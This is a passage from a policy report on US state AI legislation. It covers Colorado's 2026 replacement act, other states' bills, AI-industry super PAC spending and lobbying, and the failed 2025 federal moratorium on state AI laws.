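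The suits probably did not determine what replaced the act. A working group began drafting a new framework in the fall of 2025, months before xAI sued, and its work became the basis of the new law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. The suits may have made legislators quicker to accept the new law. Rodriguez's replacement, SB 26-189, was introduced on May 1, and FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that Polis signed it on May 14.

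### From preventing discrimination to giving notice

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, repeals the duty of reasonable care and most of the paperwork that went with it. The law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision in the same areas as before, except legal services.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
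| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; older discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Required, with relief for small deployers | Not required |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, data, limits and how they evaluated the system for bias | Uses, data and limits |
| Before a decision | Notice directly to the person | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
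| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of data, appeal to a human if technically feasible | Description of the software's role within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No report |
| Insurers | Deemed compliant | Deemed compliant, except in hiring |
| Banks | Deemed compliant if under equivalent rules | A federal credit notice can double as the state notice |
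| Hospitals | Exempt for some low-risk recommendations | Mostly exempt, except in hiring |
| Time to fix a violation | A defense for companies that find and fix problems themselves | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |

Suppose a large landlord's software gives low scores to people who have moved often, and so rejects a disproportionate number of disabled applicants. Under the 2024 act, the software company would have had to document how it tested the system for bias, and the landlord would have had to check for such bias every year. The attorney general could have sued either of them without waiting for a tenant to complain.

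Under the 2026 law, a rejected applicant learns that software played a part and can ask for a person to reconsider. That helps if the software used the wrong address history. But neither company has a new duty to check whether the score disadvantages disabled people in general. The applicant can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, though one refusal letter isn't enough to show whether there is a pattern.

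Some industries also gained from the definitions. The 2024 act exempted anti-fraud software only if it was not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The new law excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology from its definition of a consequential decision, so it probably doesn't require a bank to notify someone it refuses an account because software flagged them as a likely fraudster. The law also doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or sets them up for such decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way.

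Hospitals did best, because most of the law does not apply to organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they hire people. A hospital must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and it must disclose more when software helps decide who gets financial assistance. The legislature also favored local industry by exempting health-care providers only if they operate from a location in Colorado. A telehealth company that treats Coloradans from Texas would not qualify.

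The new law was worse for insurers and banks in some respects. It makes clear that the insurers' exemption does not cover hiring, a limit the 2024 clause lacked. Banks lost their broad exemption. A lender can use its existing federal notice only if that notice also meets the state's requirements, which mainly saves it from sending a second letter. However, the duty of care was also gone, so both industries had fewer obligations to be exempted from.

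Businesses that use AI also won a concession from the companies that sell it. The law voids contract terms that would make either side cover the other's share of liability for discrimination. It divides fault according to each side's responsibility and creates no new joint and several liability, the issue that had ended the August deal.

No witness testified against the replacement bill at its Senate committee hearing on May 5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The Colorado Hospital Association, the Colorado Technology Association and the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported it. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments, as did Consumer Reports, a union of communications workers, and the trade group for companies that sell credit and background reports. The committee approved it 5–0.

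Support from civil liberties and disability groups suggests that the bill was a real compromise. These groups also had a weak alternative, because the 2024 act was under a court order and the attorney general was not going to enforce it that summer.

### Lobbying moves to the attorney general

The new law leaves several important questions to rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027. Weiser's office filed a draft on August 11, 2026. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, the draft extends duties to midstream developers and specifies what a company must tell someone after an adverse decision. It also defines "meaningful human review" and when software "materially influences" a decision.

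How widely the law applies in practice depends on its definition of material influence. Suppose a manager reads a software ranking of 200 job applicants and interviews the top ten. The manager chose whom to interview, but the other 190 were eliminated because of the ranking. If the company could call the ranking a minor factor, it would have no duties to those 190 people under the law.

The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the draft rules' presumption about when software has a material influence, and wants a narrower test, according to its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). It also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and any duty to comply, although it acknowledged that a revised draft of October 6 already included some changes that business wanted. Technology and banking groups made similar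 requests around the October 26 hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy organization EPIC reports that consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

The department has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. It may not be able to do much more, because the legislature gave it $46,190 for the law's first budget year, enough for less than half of one full-time job.

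xAI's suit was still continuing in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The replacement removed the duty that both xAI and the Justice Department had mainly attacked, so little of the original dispute may be left to decide.

### Connecticut

Colorado and Connecticut were supposed to go first together. Rodriguez had worked with Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, also a Democrat, on identical bills that other states could copy. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes in 2024, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, another Democrat, announced that he would veto his state's version, and it died. Maroney's 2025 bill passed the Senate, but the House never voted on it or the 2024 bill.

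Insurance, Connecticut's best-known industry, got protection in the bill and does not appear to have stopped it. Maroney included a clause that deemed insurers compliant if they kept a written AI program meeting the insurance commissioner's requirements. Governor Lamont stopped the bill over a broader concern for business. He said publicly that he worried one small state regulating AI by itself would discourage innovation.

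Connecticut did pass a narrower AI law in 2026, the CART Act. Mills reports that since October 1 it has required employers to disclose in mass layoff notices whether AI was involved. This disclosure is a small burden for employers unless the answer would embarrass them.

### Texas

Texas moved from a Colorado-style bill to a narrow law within a few months. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed the first version, HB 1709, in December 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, and deployers to assess their systems' impact. Free-market groups and technology companies attacked it as too burdensome.

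In March 2025 Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June. It bans private companies from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or commit certain other wrongs. An unequal effect is not enough by itself to prove intent. If an employer's software invited 30 percent of male applicants and 15 percent of female applicants to interview, a woman could still bring a claim under employment law, but the AI law would apply only if the state could show that someone meant to disadvantage women.

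Most of the ongoing duties fall on government agencies, though health-care providers have to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. Even this narrow law has special clauses for banks and insurers. A federally insured bank counts as complying with the discrimination ban if it complies with banking law. That is stricter than Colorado's clause for insurers, which only required that insurance law cover them. The ban does not apply to insurers' services if the insurers are subject to insurance law on unfair discrimination.

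Business pressure probably explains part of this retreat, but national politics also changed between the two bills. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on taking office in January 2025, which made a broad AI law harder to defend in a Republican legislature. The clauses for banks and insurers are clearer evidence of influence by particular industries, because a general Republican preference for less regulation would not explain their special treatment.

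### Virginia

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094 in March 2025. The bill, by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, would have required reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk AI. Youngkin warned about jobs and investment and argued that the bill would be especially hard on smaller firms. Democrats controlled both chambers but were far short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

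Virginia's data center industry may not explain the veto, even though the state has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. The legislature's audit commission estimated in 2024 that data centers support 74,000 jobs and add $9.1 billion a year to Virginia's economy. That is a little over 1 percent of the state's output, about the same share as music has in Tennessee. Most of the benefit comes from building the centers, and a typical one employs only about 50 people once it is running.

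HB 2094 would have had little effect on data centers, because renting out computing power doesn't involve deciding who gets a job or a loan. Some of the largest operators, including Amazon and Microsoft, also sell AI, which gave them a reason to dislike the bill. But as data center owners, companies care more about electricity prices, land and tax breaks on equipment, which are covered by separate bills.

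Data center operators can't threaten to move a finished building, but they can threaten to put the next one in another state, such as Ohio. A governor who wants more data centers therefore has a reason to keep the state's reputation for light regulation, even on subjects that don't affect data centers. This may have influenced Youngkin's veto, but a Republican governor of a state without any data centers could easily have vetoed the same bill. Tennessee and Virginia both have a stake in AI's physical infrastructure, but there is no good evidence that this decided an AI bill in either state.

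### Why these defeats say little about catastrophic-risk laws

Rules on automated decisions apply to nearly every kind of business. The 2024 Colorado act would have covered a twelve-person company that used software to rank résumés, along with school districts, hospitals and most large landlords. Legislators heard from employers in their own districts, and they already knew many of these employers from other issues.

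Colorado is a slight problem for Olson's theory that a few large companies should lobby better than a broad business coalition. The state's technology companies were important in stopping the August deal, but the chambers and school groups also helped win the delay. Olson's point that broad groups can organize by offering members other benefits explains much of this, since the chambers and the hospital association existed long before the AI bill.

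Catastrophic-risk laws exempt nearly all of these companies. Like the New York bank that only adapted somebody else's model, a Colorado hospital or insurer that buys access to a frontier model has no duties under a law like SB 53, so it has no notices to send and almost nothing to seek an exemption from. The defeat of broad rules on hiring and lending software is therefore poor evidence that the same legislature would reject a frontier law. Connecticut, for example, has not passed Maroney's broad duties but has protected whistleblowers at frontier developers.

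Businesses that use AI can also oppose a law on frontier AI models. The California Chamber of Commerce fought SB 1047 even though few of its members could have trained a model the bill covered. Some members might have feared losing free, downloadable models, and some may oppose any new AI rule in case it leads to others. But these businesses' stake is indirect, and a bill's sponsor can reduce it by explicitly exempting users. A law against biased hiring software, by contrast, can't exempt employers without defeating its purpose.

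A more practical connection is legislators' time. After passing its 2024 act, Colorado worked on it again in two regular sessions and a special session, and Rodriguez said he had seen the capitol "come apart at the seams" three times over the policy. Legislators who have been through that may be reluctant to take up another AI bill, even one that would cost local employers nothing.

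## Are the interests behind these campaigns local or national?

The same companies and investors campaign over AI laws in one state after another, and most of them are based in the San Francisco Bay Area. That makes them a local industry in California and outsiders in New York or Illinois. But the worries they appeal to, such as job losses, are often local.

National trade groups do much of the routine lobbying on state AI bills. NetChoice fought bills in Tennessee, New York and Illinois, and TechNet did so in Tennessee and California. The Chamber of Progress criticized the California and Illinois frontier bills and, as Transformer reported, asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's. A company that belongs to such a group can oppose bills in many states without hiring its own lobbyists in each.

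A national group can speak for local people. The Recording Industry Association of America is national, but Nashville songwriters and singers testified alongside it when it campaigned for Tennessee's voice law. The American Innovators Network, by contrast, had to pay a firm to recruit New Yorkers against the RAISE Act. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the network's backers are Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator.

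### Whose money is it?

Most of the election money went through two networks of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), a filing with the Federal Election Commission, shows that the committee took in $50.3 million between August 15 and December 31, 2025. Apart from bank interest, all of it came from four donors. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the filing divides equally between the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. The filing lists the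 Brockmans as individuals and does not list OpenAI as a donor.

Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future another $25 million between them in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker by the writer Molly White. The network spends this money through one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It later added a third for candidates who favor data centers. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but White's tracker shows only $80.8 million in the super PACs. The rest may be in the nonprofit.

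Public First relies more heavily on a nonprofit of this kind, Public First Action. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on the condition that it not use the money to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic (2026)). Anthropic's money can still help indirectly, by covering the group's educational work so that it can spend other donors' money on campaigns. By September 30, Public First Action had sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its super PAC for Democrats. That was about three-quarters of what that committee had raised, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

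Public First Action's other donors are mostly unknown. The group said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that, so over $60 million came from donors the group doesn't have to name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this arrangement, because super PACs otherwise have to disclose who funds them. Leading the Future's super PACs are more open about their funding, since their main donors are named.

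Some of Public First's donors are known. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of Public First's super PACs, and Anthropic's executives and employees gave much of the other money it raised that spring (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). Anthropic also set up an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives directly to federal candidates. Employees fund it and may each give up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

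Meta has focused more on state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists Meta committees for Texas state races and for Illinois, plus two that were inactive, one with $45 million and one for California with $20 million. Meta probably has other channels, because Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races by May 2026.

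| Organization | Known donors | Known sums |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz ($50 million), the Brockmans ($25 million) | $80.8 million raised by its super PACs |
| Public First Action | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections) | Over $80 million raised by June 30, 2026 |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million in two inactive committees |
| American Innovators Network | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Over $250,000 in New York lobbying contracts in 2025 |

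The California races are the clearest case in the table of local industry money, since Meta and Google are both based in the state. Leading the Future and Public First spent most of their money on Congress, which can override state laws.

### OpenAI wants the states to match

In March 2025, OpenAI urged the federal government to override state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025)). Congress did not override them. In May 2026, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told Politico about a different plan. Under what he calls "reverse federalism", OpenAI would lobby a few large states to pass laws that mirror each other, until together they "de facto create a national standard".

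Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, says those laws should require published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He accepts that legislators will add other provisions to win votes but warns against "policy creep". He also says states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. This position explains how OpenAI could endorse the Illinois audits and oppose the Massachusetts evaluations.

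Lehane gives several reasons for the strategy. He thought California, New York and Illinois would regulate AI anyway, so the only question was how. He also argues that conflicting rules take money from safety work, especially at small companies, and that government oversight gives the public more confidence in AI.

Critics see a commercial motive. Politico described the laws OpenAI favors as a stable legal framework with few penalties and little new liability for catastrophic harm. Lehane said he had modeled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists obtained nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely regard those laws as giveaways, partly because, like SB 53, they don't let people sue.

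Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047. He is not a neutral witness, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. But he was pleasantly surprised when the company endorsed the Illinois bill, because he had expected it to ask for a version without audits.

On September 9, 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, which deals with independent risk assessments (Forkast (2026)). A few weeks earlier, it had asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead of requiring evaluations. It may have found the California terms easier to accept, or the hack may have changed its view of what it could credibly oppose.

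While OpenAI's lobbyists asked legislators to pass certain safety laws, donations from Brockman, the company's president, were helping to fund attacks on the sponsor of one of those laws. The money was his own, but a legislator might reasonably take the attacks as a warning from OpenAI.

### Anthropic wants states to go further

Anthropic also says it would prefer a federal law. When it endorsed SB 53, it argued that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic (2025)). In February 2026 it opposed federal preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards (Anthropic (2026)). In June it repeated that Congress should not block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law (Rozen (2026), *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*).

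By July 2026 Anthropic had decided that "transparency alone is insufficient". It cited the speed of progress, including one of its own models, which had found thousands of serious software flaws. It wants governments to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules and eventually be able to block dangerous models. The company has therefore backed stricter bills over time, from California's disclosure rules to the Illinois audits and the Massachusetts evaluations. In 2024, however, it asked Wiener to soften SB 1047.

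Industry critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. The company replies that its proposals cover only developers earning more than $500 million a year and would not burden start-ups. The revenue threshold addresses the concern about small companies, but Anthropic might still be able to meet a testing requirement more cheaply than Google or Meta because it already does similar work.

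The cost advantage is probably small, though, because the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts would cost a large developer only a tiny share of its revenue. A government power to block releases could matter much more, but it would apply to Anthropic's models too. A more plausible commercial benefit is reputation, because customers may prefer a company known for caution. None of this shows that Anthropic's stated concern about risk or OpenAI's about conflicting laws is insincere.

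### What did the money achieve in 2026?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker. The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, was a candidate. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives the sums spent on this race and on the closest contests in November.

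| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida 25th district | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
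| Montana 1st district | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York, but this is poor evidence that voters rejected AI regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores lost even though his supporters at Public First outspent his opponents at Leading the Future by almost two to one.

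The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42 percent of it on the Bores race, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The attacks may also have helped the other side raise money. Public First Action collected $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organizers credited a backlash against spending by pro-AI super PACs.

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores by White's count, which was nearly all of its negative spending. It therefore spent almost nothing against Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and also ran for Congress in 2026. One possible reason is that Newsom had signed SB 53 only weeks after Leading the Future launched, while the RAISE Act was still on Hochul's desk when the ads against Bores began. If the network mainly wanted to affect pending legislation, Bores was the more useful target.

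After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The November losses are hard to interpret because Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their ads. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including Singer, Public First's candidate in Florida.

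The ads also tended to be about topics other than AI. A Think Big ad in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" (Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). Winning with ads like these can make a legislator grateful to the donors, but it doesn't show that voters agree with the donors about AI.

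### Why some state lawmakers now want to fight the industry

A super PAC can influence lawmakers without winning elections if they expect it to attack them. The threat seems to have worked at first in Utah, where Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, dropped a broad bill on AI and children's safety under pressure from the industry and the White House. He then beat a state senator whom Leading the Future supported, and he now plans to revive the bill, according to PYMNTS. November's swing to the Democrats can't explain his win, because the contest was over by September. But this was a single race, and he may have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

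Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, said lawmakers became more attracted to regulation "as the polling got more negative". In Maryland, Senator Katie Fry Hester's bills on high-risk AI and companion chatbots stalled amid industry opposition. She expects a children's chatbot bill to do better next year because people now think worse of technology companies.

In South Carolina, industry money itself became a campaign issue. After super PACs connected to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham's behalf, her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline." Andrews could attack Graham for the support without explaining a position on frontier models.

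The polling behind this shift is not very specific. Anthropic cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI", but its announcement does not give the pollster or the sample size. The wording does not show whether people want rules from their state or from Congress. It also refers to the use of AI, which could make people think of chatbots and hiring software before bioweapons.

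Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. On midterm election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, although such measures probably reach the ballot mostly in places where opposition is already strong.

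A legislator can use public anger about a data center's noise or electricity use to pass a catastrophic-risk law, even though the law would address neither problem. This can work because the companies that build data centers often train frontier models or supply the companies that do. Wilson's theory allows for this, since a sponsor can draw on public attention to a related dispute. Support for the law could fade if the data center dispute is settled separately.

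### Jobs, threats to leave and ties to governors

Lehane told Politico that governors are "incredibly important" because their offices make the final decisions. He said Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would hurt their states' ability to profit from AI. A national company can therefore make a local argument about jobs and tax revenue even if most of its money and lobbyists come from elsewhere.

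OpenAI used this argument in California in August 2025, when Lehane wrote to Newsom urging him not to approve rules that could push AI start-ups out of the state, according to AINews. The American Innovators Network made a similar argument in New York ads, warning that overregulation could wipe out thousands of the state's technology jobs. Neither had to show that a particular company planned to leave. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said that no one has "an outsized seat at this table".

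Some of the national donors have personal ties to governors. Ron Conway, the San Francisco investor who helped Hochul raise money while she was considering the RAISE Act, gave $500,000 to the Leading the Future network through his firm, SV Angel, in October 2025. Hochul sent the sponsors her redline less than two months later. The sequence shows that one opponent of the bill could reach her both as a fundraiser and as a funder of the super PACs preparing to attack the bill's sponsor, but it doesn't prove that she acted for Conway.

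The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* points out that Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead Newsom's working group in California, also runs a $1 billion AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. This tie looks less important because the group recommended stricter rules than legislators eventually put in SB 53, so any influence the firm had on the report gained it little.

Governors may become less receptive to the industry as voters turn against data centers. PYMNTS reports that this opposition is pressuring even governors who had listened to the industry, including Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Greg Abbott of Texas. OpenAI's own strategy could also weaken developers' threat to leave a state. If OpenAI persuades most large states to pass the same frontier law, a developer would gain little by threatening to move from one to another.

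## Why did Congress refuse in 2025 to block state AI laws?

In the summer of 2025, Congress nearly stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws, and Republican leaders tried again that fall. Both attempts failed, mainly because their sponsors offered no federal rules to replace the state ones and because many Republicans wanted to keep their own states' laws. The music industry mattered most in the first attempt, when a senator from Tennessee held one of the few votes that could decide the outcome.

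### How a ban became a condition on broadband money

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium on state AI regulation at a hearing in May 2025, and some prominent technology executives welcomed it, according to WPLN. That month the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts.

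The Senate took up the package under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed no Democratic votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget, such as a plain ban on state laws. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition on federal broadband grants, and the new text called it a "temporary pause", as Axios (2025) reported. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on these questions, accepted the provision on June 21, according to CFO Dive.

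Under earlier versions of the proposal, a state could have lost its share of the whole $42.45 billion broadband program. By June 27 Cruz had reportedly limited the condition to $500 million of new money (Center for American Progress (2025)). The last version set aside $25 million of that to negotiate bulk discounts, which would have left an average of $9.5 million per state.

California or New York could easily have turned down $9.5 million to keep its AI laws. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) pointed out that many states would probably do so, leaving the patchwork of state laws in place. The pause would then have applied mostly to poorer states, and possibly not to the states whose laws AI companies most disliked.

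A state that accepted some of the $500 million could have risked losing much more than it received. If it then broke the pause on AI laws, the text would have let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and did not limit this to the new money. The average state's share of the original program was about $850 million. Insurance Journal (2025) described the provision more narrowly, as restricting access only to the new fund. Governors would have had to decide whether to accept without knowing which reading was right.

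### Blackburn's objection and the five-year deal

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would override her state's ELVIS Act. According to Axios, she first tried to settle the matter privately by offering Cruz a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws, civil lawsuits and laws on children's online safety.

On June 26, Cruz told Privacy Daily that his moratorium text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act in Tennessee" (*Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*). The text exempted laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, but it counted civil liability as a requirement, and the ELVIS Act lets people sue suppliers of voice-cloning tools. Cruz's assurance therefore depended on courts treating the act as a "generally applicable" law, a category the text also exempted.

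Blackburn was not reassured, and the next day her office said she would offer an amendment to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). On the evening of June 29, she and Cruz released a compromise instead. Blackburn said she was pleased that it exempted laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals" (Axios).

| Version | Length | States bound | Laws on likeness and child safety |
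|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May | 10 years | All | Not exempt by name |
| Senate text, late June | 10 years | Those taking the new money | Exempt if generally applicable |
| Blackburn's private offer | 2 years | – | Existing AI laws and child-safety laws exempt |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 29 | 5 years | Those taking the new money | Named as exempt, with a condition |

The Congressional Record (2025) has the deal's full text. In a state that had taken the money, it would have worked like this:

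1. For five years the state could not enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.
2. It could still enforce a law whose main purpose and effect was to help people deploy AI, for example by speeding up permits.
3. It could also enforce a law that put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation or civil liability.
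4. A law that did put such a requirement on AI survived only if the requirement came from federal law or a generally applicable law. The text gave examples of the latter, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, rights of publicity and a person's name, image, voice or likeness.
5. Even then, the law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

### Why lawyers thought the exemption would fail

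In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued on the night of the deal that the burden condition cancelled the exemption. They reasoned that the ELVIS Act puts a disproportionate burden on AI almost by design, because it almost exclusively targets AI and AI companies would bear nearly all of its cost.

Supporters of the deal could have replied that the condition applied only to "a body of common law" (law that judges make case by case), the last item listed before it. Arnold and Bullock thought this reading unlikely because a comma separates the condition from the whole list, and because common law is general by nature and so is the item least likely to single out AI.

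Arnold and Bullock somewhat overstate how narrowly the ELVIS Act targets AI, since its definition of voice also covers human impersonators. If Congress had blocked state AI laws, a court might well have let Tennessee keep the rule against publishing an unauthorized voice. But the rule on tools made to imitate a particular person applies almost only to AI companies, so it would have been at serious risk of being blocked.

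The best argument for Cruz is that Congress would be unlikely to name likeness laws as exempt if the condition disqualified most of them. But the exemption could have had an effect without protecting the ELVIS Act. For example, Tennessee's 1984 law put no special burden on AI, so it would have easily met the condition.

It was also unclear whether a singer's lawsuit counted as the state "enforcing" its law. Singers and labels bring most cases under the ELVIS Act, so Tennessee could have argued that the pause did not apply to those cases. A voice-cloning company would have answered that a state court enforces state law when it awards damages. Arnold and Bullock expected the new wording to cause a lot of litigation whichever reading was right.

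The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal and denied that the condition was a loophole. It predicted instead that states would pass AI rules disguised as general laws. This worry is reasonable, because without a condition a legislature could have put almost any AI rule into a child-safety bill. But a condition strict enough to prevent that would also have blocked sincere laws on children and artists, because legislators wrote many of them in response to AI.

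The deal weakened protection for states in one respect, because the new condition applied to all generally applicable laws, which the previous text had exempted outright. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed laws at risk in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. They included a 1981 Arkansas restriction on automated telemarketing calls, bans on rent-setting software, and the right of consumers in 17 states, Tennessee among them, to opt out of automated profiling.

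### Nothing in the deal protected catastrophic-risk laws

A law like New York's RAISE Act would have failed at the fourth step. It requires developers to document their safety practices and applies only to AI models, so it is not generally applicable. New York's legislature had passed the act 17 days before the deal, while California's SB 53 did not yet contain any duties on developers.

Blackburn's private offer would not have protected catastrophic-risk laws either, because no state had one yet and the offer exempted only existing state AI laws. If Cruz had accepted it, the ELVIS Act would have been exempt, but any state that took the money would have had to wait two years to enforce a frontier law.

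Hardly anyone in the debate defended AI safety laws by name. Cantwell's long list of threatened measures included a New York proposal on chatbots and suicide hotlines but not the RAISE Act. The 130 organizations that signed a joint letter included Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, but the letter concentrated on children, consumers and artists. That emphasis made sense if the aim was to win Republican votes. Senator Steve Daines of Montana, who was undecided, said he believed in federalism but feared what "states, like California and New York" were doing to regulate AI.

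### The deal collapses

Opponents attacked the deal all day on June 30. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats collected opponents' statements in *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Songwriters of North America said any moratorium would weaken "existing and future essential protections for creators". Trump allies Steve Bannon and Mike Davis complained on Bannon's show of a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

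By that evening Blackburn had abandoned the deal. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her as saying, "The current language is not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the whole provision.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, Cruz said that the deal would have passed easily and that Trump had called it "terrific". He blamed its collapse on outside interests, naming China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", but did not mention the Republican governors who had written against the moratorium. He then withdrew the deal and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, saying that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway, and the amendment passed 99–1,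 with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep the moratorium.

The margin greatly overstates the opposition. Cruz voted to strike his own provision because he had already conceded. Senators Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming also voted to strike it, though five days earlier they had told Privacy Daily that they leaned toward supporting the moratorium.

Opponents needed four Republican votes to strike the provision, even if every Democrat voted with them, according to Axios (2025). Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had all defended the states' right to legislate, so the opponents were probably at most one vote short.

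### How much did the music industry matter?

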